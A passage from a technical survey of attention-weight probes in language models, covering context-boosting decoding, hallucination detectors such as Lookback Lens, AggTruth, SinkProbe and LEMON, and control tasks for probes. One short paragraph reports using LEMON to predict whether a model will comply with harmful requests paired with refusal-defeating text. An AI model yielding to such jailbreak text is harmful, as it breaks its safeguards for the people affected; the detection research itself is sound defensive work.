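where α is 2 for base models and 4 for instruction-tuned ones. The model then generates the token with the highest adjusted score.

Suppose a passage states that a company's head office is in Lyon, but a base model learned in training that it is in Paris. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25 and "Lyon" 0.11, with a normalised entropy of 0.36. For simplicity, the probe has only two heads, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and it classifies two context tokens, "Lyon" and "River", as used. "Lyon" has attention ratios of 0.6 and 0.2, so its score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. "River" has ratios of 0.1 and 0.3, so its score is 0.16. Their shares of the total are 0.75 and 0.25. "River" is not among the ten most probable tokens, so it gets no increase. "Lyon" gains 2 × 0.36 × 0.75 = 0.54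 and ends at 0.65, above the 0.25 for "Paris".

If the model had been confident, with "Paris" at 0.90, "Lyon" at 0.05 and an entropy of 0.06, "Lyon" would have gained only 0.09 and the answer would have stayed "Paris". The method therefore mainly corrects mistakes the model makes when it is uncertain.

The restriction to ten candidates matters because very few tokens in a real passage belong to the answer. In a passage of 1,000 tokens with three answer tokens, a probe that correctly classifies 98% of the tokens in each class will flag the three along with about 20 others. Most of those 20 are implausible as the next token, and the restriction removes them.

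The next table compares the method with ordinary decoding, which always picks the most probable token. F1, which again measures word overlap, is averaged over seven datasets. One of these, NQ-swap, replaces the answer in each passage with another name, so that the passage contradicts what the model may have memorised. An answer counts as correct if it follows the passage. The last two columns give the percentage of exact matches on NQ-swap.

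| Model | F1, ordinary | F1, first version | F1, published version | NQ-swap, ordinary | NQ-swap, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 52.46 | 59.38 | 58.72 | 36.03 | 54.33 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 58.58 | 64.93 | 64.51 | 49.02 | 65.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.11 | 69.69 | 69.37 | 39.80 | 69.90 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 67.03 | 67.91 | 67.78 | 67.98 | 69.50 |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | 69.53 | 72.27 | 70.96 | 60.69 | 64.30 |
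| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 66.61 | 68.73 | 68.68 | 66.90 | 71.27 |

In the first version, F1 rises by an average of 8.95 points for base models and 1.91 for instruction-tuned ones. The second figure is probably too high because it includes an F1 of 88.88 for LLaMA2-13B-Chat on one dataset. The published version gives that score as 80.76, although the exact-match score is nearly the same in both versions. The average gains calculated from the published figures are about 8.5 and 1.4 points. For the published version, Huang and colleagues trained the probe on only 100 tokens, and exact match for LLaMA2-7B on NQ-swap rose to 53.12, compared with 54.33 in the first version. They report overall exact-match gains of 17.67% for base models and 2.25% for instruction-tuned ones, but these are relative increases, equal to about 8.2 and 1.3 points.

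Huang and colleagues explain that instruction-tuned models gain less because they are less uncertain, and the size of the correction depends on uncertainty. A few results got worse. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with long retrieved documents, exact match fell from 59.45 to 57.10 for Mistral-7B and from 71.72 to 70.05 for LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Every passage in these tests contained an answer that counted as correct, so the results don't show what the method does when the answer is missing. It might then promote another word from the passage.

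### What the labels can teach a probe

Huang and colleagues selected cases where the model got the question wrong without the passage and right with it, which tests whether the model used the passage as a whole. They did not remove individual tokens, and labelled them only by whether they belonged to the answer.

When the model copies an answer word for word, most of the "used" labels are probably right. The "unused" labels are more doubtful. *SelfElicit* (Liu, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from HotpotQA, one of the six datasets in the probe's data, whose questions require combining several facts. The question asks which South Australian city contains the home suburb of the cricketer Walter Giffen. The passage says that he was born in Norwood and, elsewhere, that Norwood is a suburb of Adelaide. A model that works out the answer from the passage needs "Norwood", but the labelling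 rule would count it as unused.

"Adelaide" also appears as the place where Giffen died and in the name of a football club. Labeling every matching token would mark these mentions as used too, even though removing them might not change the answer.

A more basic problem is that every answer token in the data comes from a case in which the model followed the passage. A probe that only recognises where the answer is would therefore do just as well as one that detects whether the model used it, so high accuracy doesn't show that a probe detects use.

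The probe might do well without locating the answer. Answers are mostly names, dates and numbers, while most of a passage is ordinary words and punctuation, and Huang and colleagues did not match answer and non-answer tokens for word type. Suppose all answer tokens and 20% of other tokens are names or numbers. A probe that detects only names and numbers would have an AUROC of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. The reported values are higher, so the probe most likely detects something more specific, but they don't show how much of its performance comes from word type.

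The success of the decoding rule is evidence that the probe often finds the answer, but it also weakens the claim that the probe detects which tokens the model uses. The rule can correct an answer only if the probe classifies the correct token as used at a step where the model ranks another token higher. Exact match for LLaMA2-7B on NQ-swap rose by 18.3 points, so this must have happened in at least 18% of the questions. In those cases, the heads attended to the right word in the passage, but the model would have written a different one without the rule.

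A context token can affect the model's probabilities without determining its answer, as in the earlier example of Sydney and Canberra. The passage often raises the correct token's rank even when the answer stays wrong, so in some of these cases the model probably did use the word, but too weakly to change the answer. The probe's labels don't measure that effect. A high score could mean either that a token raised the probability of the right answer from 1% to 40% or that the heads attended to it and later layers ignored it.

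The decoding rule also provides no causal evidence about the ten heads, because it never changes their attention. It is also unclear how much the probe adds to the gain. Huang and colleagues varied the amount of training data, the number of candidates and α, but did not test a simpler rule that promotes any likely next token that occurs in the passage. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026), a later decoding method, raises the scores of tokens according to their presence or salience in the context, and has a static variant and variants that use signals such as attention. Comparing Huang and colleagues' rule with the simpler one, with everything else held equal, would show what the attention probe contributes.

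### Evidence that the model attends to but does not follow

Liu and colleagues found the same gap between locating and using evidence without training a probe. For each sentence of the context, they averaged the attention it received from all heads in the last half of the layers as the model generated its first token. In all the model families they tested, the deeper layers attended much more to the evidence than to the rest of the context, even when the answer was wrong. For the Llama 3.1 model they tested, ranking sentences by this average separated evidence from other sentences with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93 on three datasets.

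On TriviaQA, the figure was only 0.73. Liu and colleagues counted every sentence that contained an answer as evidence there. They attribute the lower figure to the model concentrating on one such sentence when there are often several. This supports the doubt about Huang and colleagues' labels, since the model does not necessarily use every mention of the answer.

Liu and colleagues then placed markers around the sentences with the highest attention scores, told the model these sentences were important, and ran it again. On HotpotQA, exact match for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 58.9 to 68.5. Marking the whole context as important raised it only to 60.7, so the location of the markers mattered. In the first run, the model had attended to useful sentences without making full use of them. When Liu and colleagues added enough irrelevant text to make the contexts about 15 times as long, the attention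 scores still picked out a small share of the text, but answers got worse even with the markers.

Models that read text from images show a similar pattern. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Magnifying What Matters*, gave four such models pages of rendered text and found that attention to the evidence rose sharply in the middle and later layers, almost as much for wrong answers as for correct ones. They call this localization without utilization. They then enlarged the evidence to 1.5 times its normal size, left the rest of the text unchanged, and asked Qwen3-VL-8B the same 1,000 questions. Of its answers, 21.9% changed from wrong to right and 5.5% from right to wrong, which raised accuracy from 31.5% to 47.9%.

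This experiment also doesn't fully separate using the evidence from locating it. The model may have attended to the right part of the page but been unable to make out the letters, in which case enlarging them improved its reading of the text rather than its use of it. It still got 46.6% of the questions wrong with the evidence enlarged, so legibility and emphasis explain only some of the failures.

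More attention to the relevant text can accompany worse answers. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten models read a false claim that a user professes to believe and were then asked whether the user believes it. In all ten, the last token of the prompt gave the claim a larger share of its attention when the model answered wrongly. The difference remained after correcting for the claim's length and was statistically significant in nine models. The models may have been checking whether the claim was true, which the question didn't ask, but attention shares can't confirm this.

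In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024), probes on hidden states could locate the target information in a long prompt even when the model answered wrongly or claimed that the information was missing. However, the paper compares the best layer's probe with the model's answers, and locating a passage can be easier than answering a question about it.

Evidence can also go unused because a head attends to it but passes on too little of it. *CoDA* (2026) describes a method that amplifies the value vectors that agree with the evidence, so that more heads carry it forward, and reports fewer unsupported answers. This suggests that finding the evidence is not the only difficulty.

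### Controls that would separate location from use

A probe's score could reflect the type of word, the location of the answer, or whether the model used the word to answer. Huang and colleagues' data don't include cases where these possibilities predict different scores.

| Context token | Probe detects word type | Probe locates the answer | Probe detects use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, and the model follows the passage | High | High | High |
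| Answer, but the model answers from memory instead | High | High | Low |
| Answer, but the model would have given it without the passage | High | High | Low |
| Another name or date of the same type | High | Low | Low |

The test in the last row needs distractors of the same type as the answer. Suppose a passage says that a bakery opened in 1987 and changed hands in 2003. If we ask when it opened and, separately, when it changed hands, each year is the answer to one question and a distractor for the other, while its position and wording stay the same. A probe that relies only on word type would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on such pairs. A probe that locates answers would still do well whether or not the model used those tokens, so this test can't establish that it did.

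Repeating a word in the context would more directly test whether the probe identifies the mention the model uses. An experimenter could put "Adelaide" in the sentence that supports the answer and in an unrelated one, delete each mention in turn, and check whether the probe's score predicts which deletion lowers the probability of the answer. The experimenter would also have to delete both together, since either mention alone may be enough for the model to produce the answer.

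The most direct control is to test the probe on questions where the model ignores the passage, which NQ-swap already includes. With ordinary decoding, LLaMA2-7B failed to give the passage's answer to 64% of the questions, though not always because it answered from memory. An experimenter could compare the probe's scores on the passage's answer tokens when the model gave the memorised answer with its scores when the model followed the passage. Similar scores would mean that the probe detects where the answer is, whether or not the model uses it. Lower scores when the model gave the memorised answer would be some evidence that the probe detects use, though the attention heads might also have failed to find the passage's answer in those cases.

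Questions that the model answers correctly with or without the passage need a different measure. Removing the passage may still lower the answer's probability, and the drop in log-probability would show how much the passage contributed. The probe could also be trained on the drop caused by removing a token, instead of on the labels. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry train their weighting of attention heads on measured effects of this kind.

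## Detecting unsupported answers from attention

Huang and colleagues' probe scores the words of a passage, but deciding whether to trust an answer requires scores for the words of the answer. Several groups have trained probes on attention weights to provide these scores. The labels record whether the context supports a piece of generated text, so these probes detect contextual hallucinations. It is less clear how much their scores depend on the model's use of the context.

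### Lookback Lens

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, hypothesised that a model is more likely to produce unsupported text when it attends to its own output instead of the context. With *N* context tokens and *n* tokens generated so far, they compute for each head

$$\text{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}, \qquad A_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+n} \alpha_j$$

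where $\alpha_j$ is the head's weight on position *j*. This is the lookback ratio. A value of 0.5 means that an average context token and an average generated token get the same attention. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, so each generated token gets 1,024 ratios. To score a stretch of text, the method averages these vectors over its tokens, and a logistic regression turns the average into the probability that the context supports the stretch.

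To create training data, Chuang and colleagues had the model summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied passages. GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts and labelled 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct. In a check on 70 summaries, its annotations agreed with human judgements 97% of the time.

Lookback Lens was tested on two kinds of text. Marked spans come from GPT-4o's annotations, which divide answers into supported and unsupported pieces. Sliding windows are eight tokens long and count as unsupported if any part is. Only windows are available in practice, because a new answer has no annotations. The table compares the AUROC of Lookback Lens with that of a probe on the hidden states of layer 28, the best layer in earlier work on detecting false statements.

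| Probe | Trained on | Spans, same task | Spans, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Answers | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Lookback Lens | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.853 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states | Answers | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| Hidden states | Summaries | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.952 | 0.588 |

On marked spans, neither probe transfers consistently better. On windows, the hidden-state probe is far better on its own task and close to chance on the other. A hidden state has 4,096 numbers and encodes much of what the text is about, so the probe may have learned which topics and phrases go with errors in one dataset. If windows from the same response were in both the training and test halves, that would also raise its score on its own task. Lookback ratios contain less of this information, and Lookback Lens transfers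 better. However, its AUROC of 0.66 means it still scores an unsupported window higher than a supported one about a third of the time.

Chuang and colleagues also used the probe to guide generation. A head computes its weights before the model chooses the next token, so the weights at one step can't distinguish between candidate tokens. The method therefore samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, keeps the one with the highest score and repeats. On XSum, another set of news articles, a probe trained on the first set of summaries raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. The same procedure with the hidden-state probe reached only 48.9%, so most of the gain probably came from the attention scores rather than from sampling eight candidates. A text classifier trained on about 731,000 labelled examples, far more than the probe, reached 59.0%.

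The evidence from question answering is weaker. Accuracy rose from 71.2% to 74.2% with Lookback Lens and to 73.0% with the hidden-state probe. On XSum, GPT-4o both labelled the training data and evaluated the results, so the probe may have learned some patterns specific to GPT-4o's judgments. In a small check, human reviewers again agreed with GPT-4o in 97% of cases.

Many heads have positive coefficients in the probe, so a higher ratio raises the predicted probability of support, as hypothesized, but others have negative coefficients, so a higher ratio lowers it. Chuang and colleagues retrained the probe on answers, using only 100 heads at a time, and tested it on marked spans in summaries. The AUROC was 0.754 with the heads that had the most positive coefficients, 0.744 with the most negative, and 0.828 with the largest coefficients of either sign. They suspect that the heads with negative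 coefficients keep an answer consistent with itself, which requires attending to what the model has already written.

### How length changes the ratio

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 context tokens, and a head always gives 0.9 of its attention to the context and 0.1 to the generated text. After 10 generated tokens, an average context token gets 0.0009 and an average generated token gets 0.01, so the lookback ratio is 0.0009/0.0109, or 0.08. After 100 generated tokens, an average generated token gets only 0.001, so the ratio rises to 0.47 even though the head still divides its attention in the same way.

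If *s* is the share of attention on the context, the odds form of the ratio separates the two influences:

$$\frac{\text{LR}}{1-\text{LR}} = \frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{n}{N}$$

The first factor describes how the head divides its attention, and the second depends only on the lengths of the answer and the prompt. Cutting the context to 500 tokens would raise the ratio after 10 generated tokens from 0.08 to 0.15.

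Averaging per token makes sense for a head that spreads its attention evenly over all positions. As the answer grows, the context's share of attention falls, but the averaging offsets this and keeps the ratio at 0.5. A head that uses an attention sink behaves more like the one in the example, because its weight on the first token may hardly change. The ratio can't distinguish a head that spreads 0.9 of its attention over the passage from one that puts 0.9 on the first token and ignores the passage, since the first token and the passage are both part of the prompt. The probe can learn to give these idle heads little influence, but a rising ratio in such a head mostly reflects the position in the answer.

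### Attention on the passage alone

Lookback Lens counts the whole prompt as context, including the instructions and the question. Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, use only the attention on the supplied passage. They tested four features, each of which gives one number per head and generated token:

- The sum of the head's weights on the passage.
- The entropy of those weights, which is low if the head concentrates on a few tokens.
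- The average cosine similarity between the head's weights and those of the other heads in its layer. The idea is that heads become more alike when the model has nothing clear to focus on.
- The Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence that Jain and Wallace used) between the head's weights and the average weights in its layer.

The entropy and the distance require weights that sum to one. Rescaling the passage weights would hide how much attention the passage got, so Matys and colleagues add the remaining attention as one extra entry *r*. The entropy is then

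$$H = -r \log_2 r - \sum_{j} \alpha_j \log_2 \alpha_j$$

where the sum runs over the passage. If a head puts 0.4 on a single passage token, *H* is 0.97. If it spreads the same 0.4 evenly over four tokens, *H* is 1.77, although the sum is 0.4 in both cases. Measuring how far attention is from uniform gives almost the same information, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence of *m* weights from a uniform distribution is $\log_2 m - H$.

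The sum also depends on the answer's length, because attention spreads over more tokens as the answer grows and the passage tends to get less of it. Matys and colleagues therefore add the passage's percentage of the total input as a feature. With a 1,000-token passage and no other prompt text, this percentage falls from 99% after 10 generated tokens to 91% after 100. The probe can use it to correct for the passage's falling share of attention, but if errors are more common late in an answer, the probe can also use the percentage to predict errors directly.

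They retrained Lookback Lens with its published code and their own prompt, and compared it with the passage sum on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. All scores are for eight-token windows.

| Trained on | Tested on | Lookback Lens | Passage sum, all heads | Passage sum, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 0.752 | 0.727 | 0.723 |
| Natural Questions | XSum summaries | 0.643 | 0.582 | 0.670 |
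| Natural Questions | CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 0.681 | 0.697 | 0.710 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | XSum summaries | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.706 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | HotpotQA | 0.523 | 0.722 | 0.724 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | Natural Questions | 0.521 | 0.660 | 0.660 |

The results in the last column are somewhat too favourable because Matys and colleagues chose their head-selection method using these same test sets. With all heads, the passage sum does worse than Lookback Lens in two of the three tests that follow training on questions. Its clear advantage is when training is on summaries and testing is on questions, where head selection hardly matters and Lookback Lens falls almost to chance.

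Chuang and colleagues had reported 0.660 for that kind of transfer on Natural Questions, but the classifiers they released scored only 0.506 in the new setup. Matys and colleagues suggest that Lookback Lens is sensitive to changes in the prompt because it counts the instructions and the question. The results fit that explanation, but Matys and colleagues didn't vary the prompt alone.

With other models, the comparison with hidden states is mixed. After training on summaries, a probe on the layer-24 hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.860 on HotpotQA, against 0.766 for the best attention feature, but on Natural Questions the probe scored 0.768 and the best attention feature 0.853. A probe on the last layer of Gemma-2-9B got only 0.316 on HotpotQA, so it would have done better with its scores reversed. Attention features never did that badly in these tests.

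Matys and colleagues also compared each head's average features in supported and unsupported text. For most models and datasets, many heads gave the passage significantly more attention in supported text, and for some datasets almost all heads did. This supports the basic hypothesis better than the coefficients of Lookback Lens do, because the heads' features are strongly correlated, and a regression can then give one head a negative coefficient merely to correct for another.

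GPT-4o again produced the labels. An expert annotated 75 of the samples and agreed with GPT-4o at a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure can't be compared directly with the 97% in the earlier check, which isn't corrected for chance, but it indicates that these labels contain errors.

### Attention sinks as a signal

Binkowski and colleagues don't divide attention between context and answer at all. Their detector, SinkProbe, measures how strongly attention collects on a few tokens anywhere in the text. With tokens numbered from 0 to *T* − 1 and $\alpha_{ui}$ as the weight with which position *u* reads from position *i*, a token's sink score in one head is

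$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i} \sum_{u=i}^{T-1} \alpha_{ui}$$

A token's score is the average attention it gets from itself and all later tokens. In the earlier table for "Lima lies in", the score of "Lima" is the average of 1, 0.269 and 0.665, or 0.645. The score is 0.488 for "lies" and 0.090 for "in".

For each head, SinkProbe sorts the scores and keeps the *k* highest, without recording which tokens they belong to. It joins the scores from all heads into one vector and trains a logistic regression on it. With *k* = 10, this gives 6,720 features for Llama-3.2-3B. When Binkowski and colleagues added a penalty that sets unhelpful coefficients to zero, only 1% to 4% of the features remained, mostly from the middle and final layers.

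They also argue that several earlier detectors implicitly depend on sinks. Two of these are spectral methods, which use the eigenvalues of a matrix, numbers that summarise how it transforms vectors. Because of the causal mask, a head's attention matrix has only zeros above its diagonal, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, the weights with which each token attends to itself. LLM-Check, a detector from 2024, averages the logarithms of these weights. If later tokens attend heavily to a sink, they attend less to themselves, which lowers the average.

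A detector that Binkowski and colleagues published in 2025 uses the Laplacian, a matrix that describes how information can flow through a network. In their version, it is a diagonal matrix of the tokens' sink scores minus the attention matrix. This also has only zeros above the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are

$$\lambda_i = s_i - \alpha_{ii}$$

For "Lima lies in", the eigenvalues are −0.355, −0.243 and 0. Each is exactly the token's sink score minus the token's attention to itself.

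The connection to topological features is looser. TOHA, a detector for retrieval-augmented generation, treats tokens as points with a distance of one minus the attention weight between them. It merges the prompt into one point, finds the shortest network that connects every answer token to it, and adds up the lengths of the links. Suppose the first answer token gives some prompt token a weight of 0.7. The second gives the first answer token 0.6 and no prompt token more than 0.2. The shortest network links the second token to the first and the first to the prompt, with a length of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. A short network should mean that the answer is well grounded, but the network is just as short if the prompt token with the weight of 0.7 is a sink.

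Attention sums to one, so a sink in the generated text takes attention away from the context and lowers the lookback ratio used in Lookback Lens. A sink in the prompt raises the ratio even when the model doesn't use the passage. Sink strength and the lookback ratio are therefore related, but neither can be calculated from the other.

Binkowski and colleagues tested SinkProbe on four models and seven datasets and averaged AUROC over five-fold cross-validation. Each cell gives SinkProbe's score, followed by the best score among six other attention-based detectors. GSM8K and UMWP contain mathematical word problems, and the other datasets contain questions.

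| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.845, 0.835 | 0.854, 0.845 | 0.824, 0.826 | 0.811, 0.841 |
| HaluEvalQA | 0.847, 0.846 | 0.846, 0.835 | 0.890, 0.881 | 0.849, 0.837 |
| NQ-Open | 0.758, 0.754 | 0.821, 0.820 | 0.789, 0.787 | 0.787, 0.782 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.769, 0.765 | 0.764, 0.780 | 0.798, 0.787 | 0.790, 0.783 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835, 0.827 | 0.877, 0.866 | 0.88, 0.874 | 0.878, 0.866 |
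| TruthfulQA | 0.785, 0.771 | 0.761, 0.797 | 0.778, 0.775 | 0.821, 0.811 |
| UMWP | 0.757, 0.809 | 0.896, 0.877 | 0.879, 0.838 | 0.876, 0.866 |

SinkProbe comes first in 23 of 28 cases, but mostly by about 0.01 or less, which is often smaller than the variation between folds. Its figures also use the best of nine values of *k* for each model and dataset, while Lookback Lens, often among the closest competitors, has no such setting. The table is good evidence that attention contains information about errors, but only weak evidence that sink scores are the best way to extract it.

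Binkowski and colleagues interpret the signal as a shift from attention grounded in the input to computation dominated by what the model learned in training. The highest-scoring token is nearly always in the prompt and usually marks the beginning of the text. Tokens further down the ranking are increasingly in the answer, especially in mathematical solutions, and are mostly spaces, punctuation and markers of the answer's format. The formula may partly explain this, because tokens near the end of the answer have few tokens after them, and the last token's score is just its attention to itself. A token can therefore rank highly without being a sink in the usual sense.

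Binkowski and colleagues looked for a mechanism in the value vectors. In Llama-3.2-3B, the lengths of the attention outputs at tokens important to the probe differed most between wrong and right answers in the middle layers, where the probe's coefficients were also large. In some other layers, the length differences didn't match the coefficients. They state that none of this shows that sinks cause wrong answers, and propose testing whether they do by ablating heads or changing how sinks form.

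### Transfer between models

A probe with one coefficient per head can't be applied directly to a model with different heads. Chuang and colleagues tried to transfer Lookback Lens from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 1,024 heads, to the 13B version, which has 1,600. They ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear regression that predicts the smaller model's ratios from the larger model's. The original probe then scored the predicted ratios. For marked spans in answers to questions, the AUROC was 0.806, compared with 0.933 for a probe trained on the larger model. Guided decoding with the transferred probe still raised the share of correct XSum summaries by 3.2 points.

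In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) wanted a detector that works on a new model without fitting. They illustrate the difficulty with an example in which Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B were given a description of a restaurant that is closed on Mondays, and both wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday. Both models have 32 layers of 32 heads, so the lookback ratios at "Sunday" can be compared between heads at the same layer and position. The correlation was 0.04. At layer 30, head 13, the ratio was close to its maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral. Over 104 unsupported words that both models produced, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

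The low correlation would be expected even if both models contained the same kinds of heads. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. The low correlation rules out a direct transfer of coefficients, but only a successful transfer can suggest that the same signal exists elsewhere in the other model.

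LEMON is a small neural network whose score stays the same if someone renumbers the heads within any layer. It works in four steps:

1. It discards attention weights below 0.1, merges the prompt into one node and groups the answer into nodes of eight tokens.
2. Each node and each link between nodes gets a grid of attention values with one cell per head. Each answer node also gets the average probability that the language model assigned to its tokens.
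3. In the variant that did best on unsupported text, the same network processes every cell separately, passing information along the links and from earlier to later parts of the answer.
4. It averages the resulting vectors $z_{l,h}$ over all *L* layers and *H* heads per layer and computes a score for each node:

$$\hat y = f\Big( \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} z_{l,h} \Big)$$

Averaging also works with any number of heads and layers. To help with transfer, Bar-Shalom and colleagues treat the layers as interchangeable, which is a simplification because their order matters in a language model.

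LEMON was trained on five models at a time and tested on a sixth. The data were summaries, answers to questions, and descriptions of businesses written from structured records. The table gives the average AUROC on the model left out of training.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.515 |
| Lookback ratios, with heads matched by their averages | 0.571 |
| Token probabilities, without training | 0.598 |
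| Small network trained on token probabilities only | 0.645 |
| LEMON without token probabilities | 0.656 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

A version that mixed the heads according to their index numbers reached only 0.587, so ignoring their order is important. LEMON also uses probabilities. Attention alone did about as well as a network trained on probabilities alone, and combining them added 0.04 to 0.05. LEMON is also limited because it merges the prompt into one node, which makes attention on the passage indistinguishable from attention on the first token.

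Human annotators had labelled the outputs of three of the models, and the language model Qwen2.5-32B labelled the rest. LEMON's average was 0.73 on the first three models and 0.66 on the others. Bar-Shalom and colleagues checked 90 of the automatic annotations and found that Qwen often marked supported statements as unsupported, especially in answers to questions, so these errors may explain part of the gap.

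They then applied the trained detectors to ten more models, for a total of 16. The average AUROC was 0.677, compared with 0.538 for untrained token probabilities, and ranged from 0.55 to 0.79 across models. Each test had only 53 to 100 answers, and the comparison leaves out the stronger network trained on probabilities. Still, the detectors had not been trained on these models or datasets, and their average was hardly lower than before.

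LEMON's advantage over Lookback Lens mostly disappears when labelled examples from the new model are available. With ten examples, a version of LEMON adapted to the new model beat a Lookback Lens trained on the same examples by 0.022, and with more examples the two did about equally well. LEMON is therefore most useful for a new model whose output nobody has labelled.

It also runs during generation, adding 6% to 8% to the running time of Llama-2-13B, mostly for extracting the attention weights. Fast implementations of attention never store these weights, which makes all the detectors in this section harder to use in practice. In one test on questions, Bar-Shalom and colleagues stopped Llama-2-13B whenever the estimated risk passed a threshold. With the threshold set to let through 90% of the text, this reduced the rate of unsupported content by more than 43% and left 73% of the answers complete.

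### Detection without a passage

The ten additional models in the LEMON tests had no passage to read and answered general questions from parametric memory. The labels marked factual errors. A detector trained to find text that a passage didn't support worked about as well when there was no passage, so a lack of attention to the passage can't explain these results.

SinkProbe's results suggest the same. At least five of its seven datasets supply no passage, and its labels record whether an answer matches the reference answer. Binkowski and colleagues describe SQuADv2 as reading comprehension, but the models got 76% to 82% of those questions wrong, which would be surprising if they had been given the passages. Lookback Lens also did well in these tests, with an AUROC of 0.866 for Mistral-Nemo on TriviaQA, even though the "context" in its ratio was only the instructions and the question.

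Attention can also predict behaviour that has little to do with factual support. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON to predict, from the prompt alone, whether a model would comply with a harmful request followed by text designed to defeat its refusals. The better of two variants averaged an AUROC of 0.65 on unseen models. A simpler score, the average attention from the last prompt token to the system instructions, reached 0.585.

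Attention may help detect unsupported answers because it changes whenever a model is uncertain, with or without a passage. Adding attention to token probabilities improves LEMON's detection, which suggests that attention carries information the probabilities lack, but that information could still be about the model's uncertainty. The length, format and position of the text also affect attention, so they may contribute to the results. Attention may also reflect whether the model uses the passage, but the detection results alone aren't enough to separate this from the other factors.

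The labels also don't depend on whether the model used the passage. In the earlier examples, "Berlin" counts as supported even if it came from memory, and an answer based on a misread sentence counts as unsupported even though the model used that sentence. A detector that perfectly measured context use would therefore get both cases wrong. These probes can help decide which answers to check, but their scores don't establish whether the model used the passage.

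## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

People draw three kinds of conclusion from a probe's accuracy, and each needs different evidence. For example, if a probe accurately predicts from attention weights whether the supplied passage supports a sentence, people might conclude that the weights predict the label, that they represent support rather than something correlated with it, or that the model relies on that information when it writes.

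| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could be true instead |
|---|---|---|
| The weights predict the label | Accuracy above chance on new texts | The probe memorised its training examples |
| The weights represent support | Accuracy that survives controls for the probe's own learning and for position, length and word type | Unsupported sentences tend to come late, and the probe detects late sentences |
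| The model uses this information | Removing the information changes the output more than removing as much unrelated information | The information is present, but later layers ignore it |

Researchers worked out the main controls in 2019 and 2020, mostly by probing hidden states for grammar.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn a task by itself, even if the model never represented the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this a probe can do. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For comparison, they built a control task:

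1. For every distinct word, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Run" might always count as a preposition.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these random tags and test it on new sentences.

The control task gives each word a random tag. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The larger probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting that probe's hidden layer to ten units hardly changed its accuracy on real tags and raised its selectivity to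 16.6 points.

Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because the word's identity is easier to access there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task hardly resembles language, because "love" is either always a noun or always a verb in it, and the ideal model for it would only memorise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it the least selective probe by that measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags comes only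 from the probe. A hidden state encodes which word it belongs to, and the random tag depends only on the word.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline and takes a high value to mean that the representation encodes the property. I think that inference is too strong. If a probe for unsupported sentences has only learned to detect late ones, it will fail on a control task that assigns random tags to words, because position carries no information about those tags. Its selectivity will therefore be high even though it doesn't detect whether a sentence is supported. The control task has to test for the specific shortcut that the probe is suspected of using.

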